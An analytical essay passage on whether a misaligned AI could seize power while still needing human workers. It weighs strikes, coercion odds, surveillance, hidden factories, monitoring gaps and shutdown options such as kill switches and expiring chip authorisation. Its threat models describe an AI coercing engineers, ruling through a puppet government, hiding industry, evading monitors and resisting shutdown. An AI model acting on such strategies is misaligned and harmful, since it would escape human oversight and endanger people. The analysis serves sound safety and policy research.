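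More recent results are less encouraging. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only about 8 per cent of violent ones. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 1.3 per cent of the population, down from 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth had earlier found that no government had survived a campaign involving 3.5 per cent of the population, but Brunei and Bahrain turned out to be exceptions.

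Sharp's theory therefore looks partly right. Rulers depend on obedience, but people often fail to withdraw it. The success rates may also be too high, because the data leave out campaigns that never attracted 1,000 people, including those that ended at the start because people were afraid.

These campaigns also usually won without depriving a ruler of all labour. A campaign that involves 3.5 per cent of the population leaves most people at work, and succeeds if officials give up or soldiers refuse to shoot, as they may when they have family in the crowd. An AI with armed robots would not depend on soldiers, so people would have to rely much more on the strike itself.

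### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. It argues that even dictators now need soldiers, officials and a large workforce, and this need spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AIs could do all these jobs and be loyal to one person. A leader might need to automate only part of the army, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

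A misaligned AI could benefit from the same changes. Forethought considers the possibility that someone stages a coup using AIs that are secretly misaligned, and that the AIs later take power for themselves. By then, the human leader would already have persuaded or forced people to accept machines as police and officials.

Forethought also expects that AI workers might make strikes ineffective. But if machines can do all the strikers' work, the AI doesn't need to force anybody. Using robots to replace human guards is more relevant to coercion, because the AI would need fewer guards than workers. If one robot could guard 100 workers, a workforce of 20 million would need 200,000 robot guards. An AI might have that many long before it had the tens of millions of robots needed to do the work itself. People would still have to repair these robots at first, so the AI would have to watch the repairers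 especially closely.

Watching people used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million citizens, and many more informants. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be enough for 15 to watch each of 20 million workers. Unless trained to, they would never get bored or feel sorry for anyone.

An AI could also punish people easily if it ran the systems they depend on. La Boétie's tyrant needed other people to help him beat a million subjects, but software can freeze a million bank accounts almost as easily as one, so people would be less protected by resisting in large numbers. However, if the AI kept all its striking workers from buying food, they would starve and soon be unable to repair anything for it.

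### The comparison with Stalin

In the exchange about his two-robot scenario, Byrnes also asked why an AI couldn't become a dictator the way Stalin did, since Stalin had no superhuman abilities but gained control of Russia through intelligence and charisma. People say they would shut down an AI if they caught it seeking power by bad means, but Byrnes replied that they could equally have said they would jail Stalin.

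His critic answered that he had never denied that an AI could take over. Stalin, he said, was patient and already had a powerful post as General Secretary of the Communist Party. He made alliances and broke them when it suited him, and later used violence to show that nobody was safe. But Stalin didn't have to build a civilisation, because Trotsky and others had handled the logistics and the country already had industry that the Communists could take over. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to look much like this.

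So Byrnes and his critic agree that an AI could take over while people kept working. The comparison with Stalin doesn't show whether an AI could survive without human workers, since Stalin had millions of people to run his railways and power stations. It does suggest that an AI might gain control of institutions first and use force more widely once the police were taking its orders.

Stalin's example also shows that terror can deprive a ruler of people he needs. He had many of his most experienced officers shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, and the army then struggled badly against Finland, a much smaller country. An AI that treated its engineers this way could lose skills it had no way to replace.

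### How many people would it have to threaten?

Cotra's concern about coercion applies once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, objects that an AI would have to make all the relevant experts cooperate. This objection is about the present supply chain, in which those experts are numerous and spread around the world.

Whether an AI really needs all of them depends on how many people can do each job. Suppose m essential jobs remain that machines can't do, k people are able to do each one, and the AI needs just one of the k. If each person gives in to a threat with a probability of 40 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that the AI fills every job is

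(1 − 0.6^k)^m.

| People able to do each job | Chance with 100 jobs left | Chance with 10 jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 45% |
| 10 | 55% | 94% |
| 20 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the table supports both Cotra and Heninger. If five people can do each job, automating 90 of the 100 jobs raises the AI's chance of success from about one in 3,000 to nearly one in two. In Heninger's case, only one person can do each job, so every one of them has to give in. If 20 people can do each job, most of them can refuse and the AI can still fill every post.

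The AI's real odds would be worse if people encouraged each other to hold out or if a job needed a whole team, and better if one public punishment frightened everyone else. Training more people in the scarce jobs would make it harder for a handful of coerced experts to extort the public, but it would also give the AI more people to threaten.

Threatening people is also riskier than hiring them. Someone who takes a strange job on RentAHuman may never wonder who the employer is, but someone who receives a threat knows she has an enemy. Before a takeover, she can go to the police, and if the AI threatened 1,000 people, one report would be enough to start an investigation. An AI that people could still shut down would therefore do better to threaten very few of them and leave everyone else at their usual jobs.

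## What would people have to refrain from, and for how long?

An AI could have all the workers it needed and still fail because somebody cut off its electricity, so it also needs people not to interfere. They can do that by doing nothing, but it is more to ask than it sounds, because many different people could interfere, most of them in several ways.

| Who | What they would have to leave undone |
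|---|---|
| Governments | Cutting power or networks, seizing or bombing sites, freezing bank accounts, banning sales of chips and robots to the AI |
| The AI's developer | Switching it off, retraining it, cancelling its passwords |
| Electricity, network and cloud companies | Disconnecting its sites, closing its accounts |
| Other AI developers | Using their own AIs to find and attack it |
| The public | Sabotaging power lines, blockading factories, electing a government that would shut it down |

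A ban on sales to the AI is interference because it stops a trade that both sides want. A chemical company that chooses to turn down the AI's order isn't interfering, because it is refusing to work for the AI.

Sometimes a misaligned AI would need people to act, not just to refrain from interfering. In most countries a new factory needs a permit, so an official can block it by not processing the application. An AI that kept to the law would need the official to approve the permit. If it could ignore the law, or built somewhere that required no permit, it would only need the official not to interfere.

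### How many years would it take?

People would have to leave the AI alone for as long as it was building machines to replace them. In the earlier example of robots that double in number every year, this took about ten years, or four or five with a great deal of human help. The United States holds two or three presidential elections in any ten years, and each new president could reverse a decision not to interfere.

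A long wait gives somebody more chances to act. Suppose 20 governments could each do the AI serious harm, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them tries within t years is

0.99^(20t).

That is 82 per cent after one year, 55 per cent after three and 13 per cent after ten. Real governments would influence one another, so the figures are only an illustration.

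A single attack would not necessarily stop the AI. If its stock of robots doubles every D years, destroying a fraction d of them sets it back by

D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − d)) years.

With a doubling time of one year, losing half the robots costs the AI one year, losing 90 per cent costs 3.3 years, and losing 99 per cent costs 6.6. To hold the number steady, people would have to destroy half the robots every year. (Destroying the only plant that makes some essential part would do more damage than this.)

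Attacks on the robots would be much easier early on. When there are 50,000 robots, people could cause a one-year delay by destroying 25,000 of them, perhaps in a few factories. Once there are 50 million, they would have to destroy 25 million to cause the same delay. The AI therefore most needs people to hold back in the first few years, when it is least able to defend itself. That is probably also when people would have the least evidence that it was dangerous.

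### Why might people leave it alone?

People can't interfere with an AI they haven't noticed. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, says that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An AI that needed ten years without interference would need about 900 times as long.

Companies have since improved their monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses an AI to watch its agents' written reasoning. If it raises an alarm, staff have to pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten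 trials. It missed half of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. These systems watch a company's own agents, so they would help less against an AI that had copied itself to someone else's servers.

People might also know about an AI and keep it running because they would lose too much by switching it off. If AIs ran hospitals and power grids, a shutdown could kill people that same day, while the danger from leaving them on would still be uncertain. A country that switched off its AIs would also suffer all the resulting losses, while every other country would share the benefit. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials could dismiss each incident as not quite bad enough to require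 one.

A government might protect an AI that made its country rich or powerful, as the governments in *AI 2027* do. To reach the AI, other countries would then have to confront that government, which might have nuclear weapons.

Finally, the AI might be able to defend its sites. Besides gathering weapons and allies, the AIs in Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes might split up across several headquarters or go underground. People might see that these AIs wanted independence without knowing how dangerous they were. The AI could also threaten to retaliate against anyone who interfered. But a well-defended site still needs chemicals, chips and spare parts. If these come from outside, people can stop the deliveries without going near the site, so defence works best for an AI that already has most of what it needs.

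An AI could protect itself by hiding while it was small and then making itself useful as it grew. It would be most vulnerable if people discovered it before they depended on it.

### Could it hide the factories?

Alexei Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, thinks people would see an ordinary robot industry and attack it before it was finished. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he says this is why the best-known extinction scenarios depend on nanotechnology. Microscopic machines could multiply unseen and give the AI a new kind of computer and its own energy supply, so it wouldn't depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or disconnect. But many people think such nanotechnology is unlikely, so Turchin looks for a scenario that doesn't need it.

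His alternative is for the AI to gain power in one country first. It might advise a politician who wins an election and then obeys it, stage a military coup, or run an electronic system of government. He doubts that it could begin by seizing nuclear weapons, because the people in charge of them are very afraid of hacking. Once it ruled the country, it would control the country's weapons anyway.

The AI would then build its robot industry inside that country, using humanoid robots to operate machines designed for people. Finally, it would attack everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

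Turchin argues that an AI that could take over one country wouldn't take over all of them in the same way, because countries have different systems of government. A secret adviser might be enough in North Korea, while a democracy would require a puppet who could win elections. Doing all this everywhere at once would be difficult, and the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries.

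He estimates that the build-up might take about a year and says chip plants would be the main difficulty. A year looks too short, because he also says the robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy. If the country began with 1 per cent of the world's industry, that would take 6.6 doublings. Industry would have to double every eight weeks to do this in a year, which is much faster than even Binder's central estimate of four to eight months. At one doubling a year, other countries would have more than six years to notice.

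Turchin suggests building underground, though he admits that hiding an industry of this size could be difficult. Factories and data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. They have to release that heat, and satellites can detect it. The AI would also have to dispose of the rock it dug out and import whatever the country lacked.

But other countries might see the factories and still not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but North Korea built nuclear weapons even though other governments had known about its programme for years. A country full of new robot factories might look even less alarming, since most governments would like an industrial boom of their own. Turchin's AI also rules through human politicians, so foreign governments might not realise an AI was in charge.

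Heninger's argument on AI Impacts, that people would notice an AI practising chip making or grid repair, has a similar weakness. Although the practice would be hard to hide, the AI might not need to hide it, because companies want robots that can do this work. They would pay for the practice and advertise the results. Meta is already testing robots that repair servers, and few people see this as preparation for an attack. People could know exactly how well the robots did the work without knowing what an AI would eventually use them for.

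### Would people notice in time?

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk used three scenarios to test whether people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for an AI to kill them all. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads. The team considered disease a plausible threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could be deadlier, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

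In the climate scenario, the AI would produce a few hundred million tonnes of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. This is less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, but it could make the planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
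- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people.

According to the RAND study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

The RAND team also found that threats on this scale would develop slowly enough for people to notice them. This finding is most convincing for the climate scenario. Making 300 million tonnes of gas in ten years would require factories producing 30 million tonnes a year, and the AI would have to conceal them, their purpose and the resulting warming. The finding is less convincing for disease, because a laboratory can be small and people might notice nothing until the first patients fell ill. By then they would have time to isolate themselves but not to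 prevent the attack.

Existential Risk Observatory replied that the study had started from the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender, about one death per 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could spend decades building its chemical plants, and people would notice but be unable to stop it.

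A slow threat gives people useful warning only if they can still act on it. But the Dutch example also shows that surrender need not be permanent, since Allied armies drove the Germans out within five years. Other countries could likewise drive out Turchin's AI while it ruled only one country. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be nobody outside its control to help.

### What could people do once they noticed?

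RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which groups of 11 to 14 people, some of them current or former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

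In all four exercises, the players doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they would have needed the companies that owned it to cooperate. They wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, but said the country had not done the thinking needed to write one.

They also struggled to decide whom to act against. If China had launched the attack, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared to confront China near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, so an AI might gain time just by leaving governments to suspect each other.

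The exercises lasted only two hours each, and the players did not have to prepare. They are therefore good evidence that the United States had no plan in 2025, but not that a good plan is impossible.

Even with a plan, the available tools might not work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world and can survive without human maintainers. It examines three options the United States might try quickly, without waiting for other countries to agree.

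One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, sending out pulses that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. The walls of a data centre might protect the chips inside, while the pulses could cripple the power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and strike back.

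Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all of them stopped, stored copies of their records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could keep using the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 major exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important cables might disrupt most traffic, but it would also disrupt banks, emergency services and armies.

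The last option is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. This idea is still speculative, and it might create a second AI that nobody could control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread this far. He thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably do less harm than the more extreme measures, if people knew where the AI was running.

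### Staying at home or pulling the plug

Vermeer's AI is so hard to stop partly because he assumes it doesn't need human maintainers. As long as an AI depends on people's labour, they can stop it by not working, but after that they have to act against it.

A strike needs no weapons, and the strikers don't have to know where the AI is. If enough chip engineers stopped work, no AI anywhere would get new chips, including one hidden on stolen servers. But almost every capable worker would have to join, perhaps for years if the AI could run on its existing chips. A strike by power workers would take effect faster, but it would cut off hospitals as well as data centres.

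Acting against an AI takes fewer people but requires better information. If the AI has copied itself to s sites and people have a probability p of shutting down each one, independently of the others, the chance that they get them all is

p^s.

If people have a 95 per cent chance of removing the AI from each site, independently of the others, their chance of removing it from every site is 36 per cent for 20 sites and 0.6 per cent for 100. One surviving copy could start spreading again, so people might have to repeat the whole operation.

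| | The AI still needs human workers | The AI no longer needs them |
|---|---|---|
| It runs at a few known sites | People could disconnect it or refuse to work | People would have to disconnect or attack it |
| It has copies around the world | A strike would reach every copy, but would take a lot of people and perhaps years | Vermeer's case, for which nobody has a reliable method |

Software can spread around the world in hours, while replacing tens of millions of workers would take years. For much of that time, people might be unable to find every copy of an AI but still able to refuse to work for it. This makes it worth keeping AI dependent on human labour, even though a strike would be hard to organise.

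People also need the means to act. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that by the time AIs produce more chips and power without people than with them, every country will rely on an entirely automated military. She thinks AIs could then easily take over if they wanted to. If the automated soldiers obeyed the AI, people would lose their best means of attacking it at about the same time as they lost the ability to go on strike.

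Governments would therefore need to track where AIs are running and how much human work they still depend on. Somani and colleagues recommend sharing information about computing resources, which would help governments track where AIs are running. On human work, Cotra suggests in her conversation with Lee that the minimum number of people AIs need, and how specialised those people must be, will probably matter more to policymakers than full self-sufficiency.

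This dependence would still be hard to measure. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that were only just able to do it alone, so we might not notice when they reached that point. The same is probably true of factories. Sending a chip plant's staff home for a month would show how well it ran without them, but it would also give an AI the practice that Heninger warns about. It would be safer to record how often people have to step in at each plant, what they do, and how many others could do it.

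Governments could also try to keep people in key jobs. *The Intelligence Curse* argues for deliberately developing technologies that keep humans relevant, mainly because powerful institutions might otherwise stop investing in ordinary people. Keeping people in these jobs could also help them retain the ability to stop an AI by refusing to work, but only if the machines depended on their work. A technician who isn't needed may still be useful if she can disconnect the machines by hand, and some of RAND's players thought critical systems might need manual backups and shutdown switches. Someone would have to pay her, though, and a company that kept unnecessary staff would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

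Another proposal could let people stop an AI by doing nothing, even after machines had learned every job. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. If the authorisation expired every month, people could stop the chips by not renewing it. For this to work, all the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate, and engineers would have to make the current technology much harder to bypass. The AI might also deceive or threaten the few people who issued the authorisations, and once it could make its own chips, it could leave the mechanism out.
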